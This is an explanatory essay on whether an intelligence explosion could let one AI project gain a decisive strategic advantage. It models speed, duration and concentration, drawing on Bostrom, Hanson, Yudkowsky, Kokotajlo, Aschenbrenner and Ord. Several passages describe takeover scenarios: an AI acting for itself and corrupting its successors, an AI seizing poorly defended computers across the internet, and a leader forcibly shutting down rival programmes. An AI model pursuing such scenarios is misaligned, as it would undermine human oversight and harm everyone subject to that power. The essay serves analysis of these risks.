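# Decisive strategic advantage from an intelligence explosion: how speed, duration and concentration would decide who wins

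## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and the three factors behind it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered what might follow if one group built machines far more capable than people before anyone else did. Much of the debate since then concerns one route to such an advantage, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The project in front at that moment could pull so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Whether an intelligence explosion would end in dominance depends on how fast capabilities rise, how long the rise lasts, and how much of it happens inside one project.

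### Dominance, and what falls short of it

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". This leaves open how anyone would recognise that level, and the paper also offers a stricter test: the holder has an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents, and its position is hard to overturn. An army that wins every battle this year would fail this test if its enemy will have copied its weapons by next year.

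Whether an AI system's abilities are enough for a decisive strategic advantage also depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability in all areas. Even the first project to build one might not dominate, because rival systems only slightly less capable could still resist it, and there may be no fixed level of capability at which dominance begins.

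A company could own an entire market and still answer to courts, tax collectors and armies, so commercial success alone is not a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, uses a separate term for economic dominance that grows out of a temporary first-mover lead. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to force than to get away with seizing the world's resources. He added that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant thought this was the wrong comparison, since a project strong enough to overcome the world's main armies would not need to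 out-produce the world.

Military superiority comes closer, but there are degrees of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries but nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", in which deterrence fails and rivals are at that state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

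The power to destroy is not enough either. Several states can already devastate their enemies with nuclear weapons, but none can rule the world by doing so. An AI system that wiped out humanity but was destroyed in the attempt would never have held a decisive strategic advantage. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

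### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in a volume dated 1966. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Later writers, among them the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), quote a short argument by Good. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, the machine could design machines better than itself, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

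Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A better successor more or less follows from his definition, but an explosion also requires the improvements to continue without dwindling. Suppose a machine builds a successor 10 percent better than itself, which builds one 5 percent better, which builds one 2.5 percent better, with each gain half the last. However long the chain, the final machine will be no more than about 21 percent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this objection in economic terms: an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some input other than intelligence runs short. Economists use one number, the returns to research effort, to summarise how growing effort compares with the increasing difficulty of the problems.

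Writers also disagree about what the word "explosion" covers. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations behave this way, but Ord, who studies them, doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen in reality. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) more usefully defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

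In this loop, AI systems do AI research by writing code, running experiments and proposing ideas. Some of that work produces improvements, perhaps a training method that gets more out of the same hardware. The developer uses these to build a better AI system, then sets the new system to the same research. The new system can do a larger share of the work, does it faster or better, or costs less to run, which lets the developer run more copies. More research gets done in the next round, so the system after that arrives sooner or improves by more.

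People, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can form the feedback loop together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, provided that the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. No single program has to rewrite its own code. The chip industry has long had a similar loop, in which better chips power the software that engineers use to design better chips. People still have to do most of the thinking there, so their numbers and pace limit the loop. On Chan and colleagues' account, AI research could be different because AI would do a larger share of the work. Full automation of AI R&D, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of an AI company's researchers and engineers, would remove the human limit.

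Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI alone has the hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily supply by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error, while leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may be wrong. Progress also wouldn't be thousands of times faster with 20 million researchers, since many would duplicate each other's work and all would compete for hardware to run experiments. Each round of the loop also takes time, called its generation time, and a large part of that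 is currently the three months or so needed to train a new leading model.

### Units of progress

Compute is the hardware and the amount of calculation used to develop and run AI. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days supply a million chip-days of compute, as do 20,000 chips running for 50 days. Software progress is AI improvement from any source other than more compute, such as better algorithms, data and training methods. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by how much less compute is needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut that compute by a factor of 700, so a job that once took 700 chip-days now takes one.

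Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this definition in terms of how much more hardware the old software would have needed to reach the same result. A developer that triples its chips and makes its software four times as efficient has 12 times the effective compute.

Growth on this scale is easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the recent growth of effective compute at roughly tenfold a year, so one order of magnitude is about a year of progress at that pace. The figure is rough. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the doubling time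 of effective training compute at about three months, which is sixteenfold growth a year. Forethought's numbers also imply that a generation of models, measured by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, is about three orders of magnitude.

Effective compute is only a proxy for capability. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to weigh doing the same tasks more cheaply against doing tasks that were previously out of reach. Making a mediocre researcher a thousand times cheaper to run may be worth less than having one brilliant researcher.

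### Where the loop can run

Forethought describes three places where AI could feed back into its own improvement.

- **Software:** AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods, and a developer can use the results as soon as it has trained or adjusted a model, within days or months.
- **Chip technology:** AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that the same factories turn out more powerful chips, after a delay of many months for refitting and printing.
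- **Chip production:** AI systems and robots build and run more chip factories, each of which takes years to construct.

Forethought expects automation to reach software first, then chip design, then factories and robots, with a different amount of room for improvement in each. Who gains also depends on which of these the feedback loop includes. Leading AI companies already have everything a software loop needs, so the owners of algorithms and large stocks of chips would keep most of the benefit. Once the loop includes chip design, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share in the gains through their semiconductor firms. Adding factories and robots would favour countries with a strong industrial base, including China.

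### Speed, sustainedness and concentration

Speed is how much AI capability rises per unit of time, compared with the recent pace. If effective compute normally grows by one order of magnitude a year, growth of five orders of magnitude in a year is five times the normal speed. Sustainedness is the total progress made during the fast period before it slows or stops, which could be two orders of magnitude or ten. Concentration is one project's share of the gains and of the inputs that produce them.

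Any of these factors can be high while the other two are low. When a street gets fibre broadband, every household's connection may become ten times faster in an afternoon. The change is very fast, but it is over by evening and gives no household an advantage over its neighbours. A class of children learning to read shows high sustainedness alone. Their progress lasts for years and takes them very far from where they began, but it is slow and the whole class shares it. A baker with a secret recipe shows high concentration alone. She gets all of the benefit, but the recipe took her years to develop and her bread is only slightly better than the bread next door.

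Speed matters because faster AI progress turns the same lead in time into a larger gap in capability. Duration limits how large that gap can become. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, which would give rivals a fixed target to catch up with. Concentration determines whether there is a gap at all, since progress that everyone shares doesn't change their relative positions. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if advanced AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

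The factors also affect one another. More room for improvement gives progress more time to accelerate, so an explosion that goes further will probably reach a higher top speed. Slow progress tends to spread, because competitors have time to copy it or make their own discoveries.

Researchers disagree about how fast AI must improve to produce a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce one, especially if they surprised the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if progress were slower. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that slower progress could also produce one. He was responding to the common view that one project was unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, so growth would look more like the Industrial Revolution,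 with no single winner. He relied on historical analogies and described his argument as at best one among many.

### Who the leading project might be

A company could run the leading project, since companies build the most capable systems today, but so could a state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes and opposes a strategy in which a nation races to build superintelligence, hoping to gain enough military advantage to take over the world.

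A small group inside either could also gain the advantage. Grace remarked that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with the first atomic bombs, but that a small group within the Manhattan Project would have found it hard to do so. The bombs depended on crews, factory workers and officers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. AI could weaken that safeguard. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs, and that insiders with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence key decision-makers.

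Finally, the holder could be an AI system acting for itself, the main case in Bostrom's book. Such a system might begin by corrupting the successors it helps to build. What counts as concentration depends on who the holder is. Progress confined to one country may still be spread across several competing companies, and even within a single company, a few staff may control it.

### The kinds of evidence

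Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so all the evidence about one is indirect. Arguments like Good's are only as strong as their premises, which are disputed. Growth theory supplies equations that economists have tested on growth of a few percent a year. Estimates from past research data come from a period when compute was growing quickly alongside software, so it is hard to isolate software's contribution. Simulations and expert forecasts depend on their assumptions. AI companies measure how much of their own research AI now does, but helping with research is some way from a reliable, sustained and largely autonomous process of improvement, a distinction that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* emphasizes. Market data show how far apart developers are now, before full automation. Historical cases and strategic models deal with power directly, but the cases involve other technologies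 and the models involve imagined players. The closest thing to a current estimate is a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who find that the feedback in AI research is getting stronger but is still too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people or compute.

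## Why a few months' lead could become a large capability gap

If two AI projects follow the same path four months apart, the follower reaches each level of capability four months after the leader. The lead in time stays constant, but the gap in capability depends on how much the leader improves in four months. That gap would be modest at the recent pace of AI progress but could be enormous during an intelligence explosion.

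### Turning time into capability

A follower t years behind is where the leader was t years ago, so the gap between them is what the leader has gained since then. If the leader gains g orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, the gap is g × t orders of magnitude. At the normal pace of about tenfold a year, g = 1.

At that pace, a four-month lead is a third of an order of magnitude, or about twice the follower's effective compute. The same four-month lead becomes a 10x gap at g = 3 and about a 2,150x gap at g = 10, when a decade's worth of growth takes one year. A follower could close a twofold gap by doubling its chips, but it could not buy 2,150 times as many.

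The fast growth ends at the effective limits, the level beyond which nobody can improve the software or hardware any further. D is the number of orders of magnitude between the level where the fast growth starts and these limits, so the leader covers this distance in D/g years. The largest gap is roughly the smaller of g × t and D, because if D/g is less than t, the leader reaches the limits before the follower has started. The follower catches up about t years after the leader stops.

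With g = 10 and D = 6, the leader reaches the limit after about 7 months and the follower after about 11. The gap widens for the first four months, while the follower is still improving at the normal pace, and levels off at about 2,150x when the follower's own explosion begins. It starts to shrink when the leader reaches the limit and closes when the follower does. For roughly six and a half months, the leader has more than a hundred times the follower's effective compute. A faster explosion would widen the gap, but above 18 orders of magnitude a year the leader would cover the whole distance within its four-month lead, and extra speed would add almost nothing.

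Bostrom similarly compared the length of a takeoff, the period of rapid improvement, with the usual time lag between competing projects. As Katja Grace summarizes his argument, a faster takeoff produces a larger gap between projects, and the leaders of some past technology races were ahead by a few months to a few years. A takeoff lasting weeks would therefore probably end before a second project began one, while a takeoff lasting decades would leave time for many projects to take part. The outcome is harder to predict when the takeoff lasts about as long as the lead. Bostrom thought that if progress was accelerating, even a project that started just behind the leader could be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence.

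### Why acceleration matters

If both projects grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader's relative lead stays constant, however fast that growth is. A leader with twice the follower's effective compute will still have twice as much after both have grown a thousandfold.

If progress accelerates, however, the capability gap grows even though the lead stays at four months. Suppose the leader starts at the normal pace and doubles its speed every four months. It gains a third of an order of magnitude in the first four months, two-thirds in the next four, then one and a third, then two and two-thirds. The follower is always four months behind, so the gap at the end of each period equals the leader's gain during it, which is about 2x, then 5x, 22x and 460x.

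*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that once AI systems do the work of AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", so even a small lead would become insurmountable. One source for this view is an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

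The ratio of the leader's capability to its rivals' grows while progress accelerates, stays constant when growth is exponential, and shrinks when progress slows, so it is too strong to say that the lead can "only grow". If the leader reached the top and waited, rivals would catch up within months unless it had some further advantage. To make its superiority permanent, it would have to use it while it lasted, and proponents of this view expect it to do so. Amadori and colleagues write that the winner could forcibly shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by attack.

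### Would the gains stay in one place?

So far we have assumed that the follower learns nothing from the leader and that neither learns from anyone else. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a debate on blogs in which a central question was whether one project could keep its gains to itself. The debate later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

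Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which picks a set of tools that help improve one another and spends millions on many rounds of improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main advances for its own developers. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

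Of the people Hanson knew, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team gave a demonstration that included the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood what was coming long before most people, and his skilled team used its own tools to build better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, having displaced hardly anyone. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had visited the future and seen modern software. Hanson argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

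Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a competition ends up. The margin tends to be wider when competitors have unequal resources, when each win makes the next one easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be narrower when firms need parts from one another, share technical standards or leak information. He thought leakier information was the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated every alternative.

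Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and advantages that build on themselves together explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and he saw no reason why an AI should benefit more from its earlier successes than a team of people with good tools.

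They also disagreed about how AI improves. If a few architectural ideas make most of the difference, the project that finds them first could jump ahead, but there may be no decisive idea to find if progress consists of countless details. Hanson, whom Grace quotes on this point, had spent nine years as an AI researcher and never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference over another, while getting the details right mattered far more.

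Engelbart's failure is better evidence about tools for people than about automated research, because a limited number of engineers still had to do the thinking. A company running millions of AI researchers might accumulate the thousands of small insights Hanson describes without any outside community, so progress could depend on such insights and still stay within one company. But a million copies of the same system might all overlook a fault that a large community of users would discover by using the product in ways its makers never considered.

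### The rest of the world combined

Hanson's doubts lead to a broader objection, that a single project does only a small part of the world's research and so would seem to need to out-innovate everyone else combined to stay ahead. Christiano made a version of this argument in Grace's reading group. He wrote that a small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. He added that the group will usually prefer to sell or lease its technology, since a technology is more useful the more widely people use it. Grace gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power.

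Christiano allowed for one exception, which he thought fairly unlikely. If AI research suddenly became much more important than anything else, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent, because the resources it already had would have become far more valuable.

Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the leader doesn't have to match everyone else's output, because it can use that output too. If the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year, the leader secretly discovers another 10, and its closest rival secretly discovers 5, then the leader can use 100 ideas and the rival only 95, even though the leader discovered just a tenth of the ideas it uses. The leader only needs to keep more ideas secret than any single competitor does. The others could form a coalition and withhold their discoveries from the leader, but they would have to prevent leaks across many organisations,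 while the leader only has to prevent its own.

He also argued that the necessary lead could be short. He had in mind a "soft takeoff", a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. His example was Germany in 1939 facing the world of 1910, though one reader objected that its tanks would soon have run out of fuel. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between just under four months and three years, and companies quite often have leads of that length.

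A few months later, Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead if its rivals find 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead if everyone finds ideas ten times faster.

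He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. If neither project shares anything, the distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

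The same problem affects g × t, which assumes that all of the leader's progress is private. Suppose part of it comes from public research, which the follower gets immediately, and the follower takes four months to rediscover the rest. At g = 10, a leader whose progress is entirely private has the full 2,150x gap. If 30 percent of its progress is private, the gap is 10x. If only 10 percent is private, the gap is about 2x, the same as at the normal pace with no sharing, so sharing has cancelled the effect of the tenfold speedup on the leader's advantage.

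Kokotajlo still thought that one company could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no calculation to support this judgement. When a reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas after all, he conceded that it might. In that case, a leader with 100 secret weapons designs would keep its full advantage until its rivals found some of them, even if everybody's research sped up.

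Speed, sustainedness and concentration each affect a different part of the outcome, as these examples show. All of them assume a four-month lead.

| Which factors are high | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and concentration | g = 10, D = 2, nothing shared | **A brief window.** The gap reaches roughly 100x and closes after about 6 months. |
| Speed and sustainedness | g = 10, D = 6, 90 percent shared | **Many powers.** Everyone improves a millionfold, and the leader is only about 2x ahead. |
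| Sustainedness and concentration | g = 1, D = 6, nothing shared | **A narrow lead.** The gap stays at about 2x for six years, which gives rivals time to copy or outspend the leader. |
| All three | g = 10, D = 6, nothing shared | **Possibly one power.** The gap reaches about 2,150x, but closes after about 11 months unless the leader stops its rivals. |

### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a few months' lead could become a large capability gap. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that algorithms have recently improved by about half an order of magnitude a year. He then imagines AI systems doing the work of 100 million human researchers on algorithms, day and night. A limited supply of chips for experiments would hold them back, but he thinks they could use those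 chips at least ten times as effectively by avoiding bugs, testing ideas at small scale and choosing better experiments. Algorithms would then improve by five or more orders of magnitude in a year, about as large an increase as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

At five orders of magnitude a year, a four-month lead is a gap of about 46x, which is a third of the way from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in orders of magnitude. The difference in quality would be clear, but it isn't obvious that it would be enough to overpower a well-armed state.

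The gap might also come and go. Aschenbrenner expects developers to do only one or a few big training runs during the explosion, saving up several discoveries for each. If the leader trained a new system every six months and gained two and a half orders of magnitude each time, a follower four months behind would face a gap of about 300x for four months, then none for two months, then 300x again. A leader that wanted to use its advantage would need to act soon after finishing a new system.

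In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner writes that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could ...", because months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman systems. He suggests that the first superhuman systems could perhaps disable an enemy's forces by hacking, or guide drones that threatened every opposing leader, before whoever held them had built much else.

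For a lead of one to three years, Aschenbrenner makes a different argument, based on the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology and destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of technology. But four months would equal only a little over three years, and armies routinely fight opponents whose equipment is three years newer. The case that a lead of months would be decisive therefore depends almost entirely on what the AI systems could do by themselves, especially through hacking, and Aschenbrenner qualifies that claim with "perhaps".

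Aschenbrenner makes a stronger case that a two-year lead would be very different from a two-month one. If AI advances by his five orders of magnitude in a year and progress then stops, a two-month lead would give a gap of about 7x. With a two-year lead, the leader would finish its explosion a full year before the follower began. It could also pause for six months to make sure its systems were safe, which Aschenbrenner thinks might be necessary, and still be ahead. A project only two months ahead would lose first place if it paused that long and its rival didn't.

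### Where the premises could fail

The calculations assume that both projects follow the same path, which is unlikely. The follower might have more chips or take fewer precautions. Kokotajlo's list of factors that could lengthen a lead includes the leader finding it easier to attract talent and investment, or lobbying for regulations that hold back its competitors. Yudkowsky suggested a more aggressive possibility, in which an AI takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

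It is also unclear how far the leader can pull away before its research is largely automated. Grace pointed out that until a project's own AI supplies most of its improvement, that improvement must come from the rest of the world. So if the project is advancing quickly at that stage, the rest of the world probably is too.

Imitation would shorten the lead. If a rival would need a year to discover the leader's methods but can steal and use them within three months, the leader is only three months ahead. Aschenbrenner warned that poor security made theft from American AI companies almost trivial for China, which could take the algorithms or even the finished systems and start its own intelligence explosion. He also noted that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were very simple, such as adding a neural network layer's input to its output. Ideas that simple should be easy for AI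 researchers to find, but also easy for rivals to copy.

Even so, theft may not keep up with an intelligence explosion. Three months of progress is worth about 1.8x at the normal pace and over 300x at g = 10, so secrets that take three months to arrive would leave a thief much further behind during an explosion. Kokotajlo expected leaks and espionage to speed up less than AI research, because they still depend on people working their way into organisations. People disagree about how long a thief would need after getting the secrets. One member of Grace's group read Bostrom as saying that a rival watching the leader closely might still take months to change its approach, and asked why the rival couldn't simply run the stolen code.

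These calculations also assume that nobody interferes with the leader. In practice, a government might nationalise the project, cut off its electricity or force it to share its technology. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expected powerful states to want to monitor or take over AI projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. He thought they could easily monitor a very large project, but might miss a small one that had been secret from the start. If a gap opens and closes in 11 months, a government has little time to pass a law, but more than enough to send in the police.

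The last premise is that effective compute can serve as a proxy for power, though having 2,150 times as much of it doesn't make an army 2,150 times as strong. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, which would help turn better AI into better weapons. But someone would still have to build those weapons, which a state could do much more easily than a company. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that the company wouldn't have to fight the state if it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery".

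Whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage also depends on who owns the AI systems. Grace noted that copies of one AI system could together be more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, if the developer had sold them to thousands of customers who each used them for their own purposes.

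## What growth theory says about acceleration and its end

Progress may not accelerate even if AI systems build better AI systems, because ideas may become harder to find. Economists have long studied why technology in general keeps improving when each discovery seems to take more people than the last, and most models of an intelligence explosion borrow the equation they use.

### The standard model

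Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. Applied to AI, A is the quality of the software, L is the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Delta (δ) stands for the productivity of each researcher. Lambda (λ) allows for people duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. Beta (β) allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 1, every doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially anyway because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has grown too.

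AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. If the software's efficiency, A, doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the number of researchers is L = C × A. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

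Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is equivalent to the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, being above 1.

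If r is 1, the workforce grows just fast enough to make up for the harder problems, and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The table below shows how much this matters to a leader. It assumes that the first doubling takes four months, that both projects have the same number of chips and share nothing, and that the follower starts four months after the leader. The values of λ and β are illustrative.

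| λ | β | r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Leader's improvement after 20 months | Gap after 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 4, 4.9, 6.1, 7.5 | 13x | 1.5x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 32x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.1 | 11,000x | about 107x |

The gap is 2x after four months in every row. By month 20 it has shrunk in the first row, stayed the same in the second and grown enormously in the third.

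Although r determines whether progress accelerates, how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.16 and β is 0.1, r is still 1.6, but each doubling takes 96 percent as long as the last. In the model, A reaches infinity after about 21 months with the values in the table's third row, but takes more than eight years with these smaller ones. We therefore can't tell from r alone whether rivals would have months or years to react.

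The equation also implies that a follower with more chips could overtake the leader. Progress is proportional to C^λ, so if λ is 0.5, a project with four times as many chips makes the same progress in half the time. If the leader needs 12 months to reach the effective limits, that follower needs six, so it could start four months late and still finish two months before the leader.

The equation includes no limit to progress. Diminishing returns apply in the same way to every doubling of A, so they can slow its growth but never stop it. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because AI will run into computational and physical limits, but the distance to those limits has to be estimated outside the model. That distance also affects the peak growth rate. When λ exceeds β by 0.3, each order of magnitude of progress doubles the growth rate, so it would reach four times its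 starting value if the explosion ended after two orders of magnitude and about 60 times if it ended after six.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

A curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date has a vertical asymptote, or singularity. Real progress would leave such a curve at some point, but it might first follow the curve closely for a while and rise a very long way. Human population growth is a partial precedent. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population grew faster as it got larger, roughly as a model of this kind predicts.

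Ord's general version of the equation is dA/dt = k × A^exponent, where k is a constant. In the standard model, the exponent is 1 + λ − β, which is 1.3 in the table's third row. An exponent of 0 gives a straight line, and an exponent of 1 gives exponential growth. Any exponent above 1, however slightly, gives a vertical asymptote, though other equations can produce growth faster than exponential without one.

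Ord shows that this is a result of using powers of A. He gives a different equation:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

The growth rate here is log(A), which rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential. A grows as a double exponential, so the number of orders of magnitude grows exponentially. If A is one order of magnitude up after some interval, it might be two up after the next, then four, then eight. A eventually passes any given level, but it doesn't become infinite in finite time.

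He suggests one way growth could be faster than exponential without reaching an asymptote. If each AI researcher becomes a little more productive as their number grows, each one's contribution might be proportional to the logarithm of that number. He admits that this possibility is narrow as long as progress is continuous. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the asymptote back, and a little more duplicated effort could reduce growth to an ordinary exponential or less.

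A leader doesn't need a vertical asymptote to pull far ahead. In the earlier example where the leader doubled its speed every four months, its progress was a double exponential, which created a gap of 460x after 16 months.

### The time each round takes

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if each tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a system before it can do research. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are too short to notice, but the steps in AI research can last months.

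Suppose each round adds A² to A, a rule that would produce a vertical asymptote if progress were continuous. Starting from 10, A goes to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million, but it is finite after every round. If all rounds take the same time, only a finite number of them can happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. Faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote was unusual in the continuous model, but it is the normal result when progress comes in rounds of equal length.

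Growth has an asymptote only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

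Even if the time per round shrinks towards zero, infinitely many rounds may not fit into a finite time. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3, so that round n takes 12/n months. The first 10 rounds take about three years, the first 100 just over five, and the first 1,000 about seven and a half. The total grows without limit as rounds are added, so infinitely many rounds would take forever.

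Ord's theorem is that A has a vertical asymptote if and only if the rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity. If round n takes 12/n months, the total time is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if each round multiplies A by two to the power of A. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, so that the total time is finite, there is an asymptote even if each round adds less than the one before, provided that the gains still add up to infinity.

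Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to fall to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving the main training run takes months. A developer can improve the software around a model (the tools and instructions that let it carry out tasks) in seconds, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also lists training time as one of two major obstacles. The other is the fixed supply of compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite conclusions about that obstacle under two sets of assumptions.

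Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could get around the wait by continuing to improve one model after its main training run, or by using more efficient training to reach a given level of capability sooner. They say it is unclear how far either could go.

Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases if rounds have a minimum length and each one improves A by the same percentage. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

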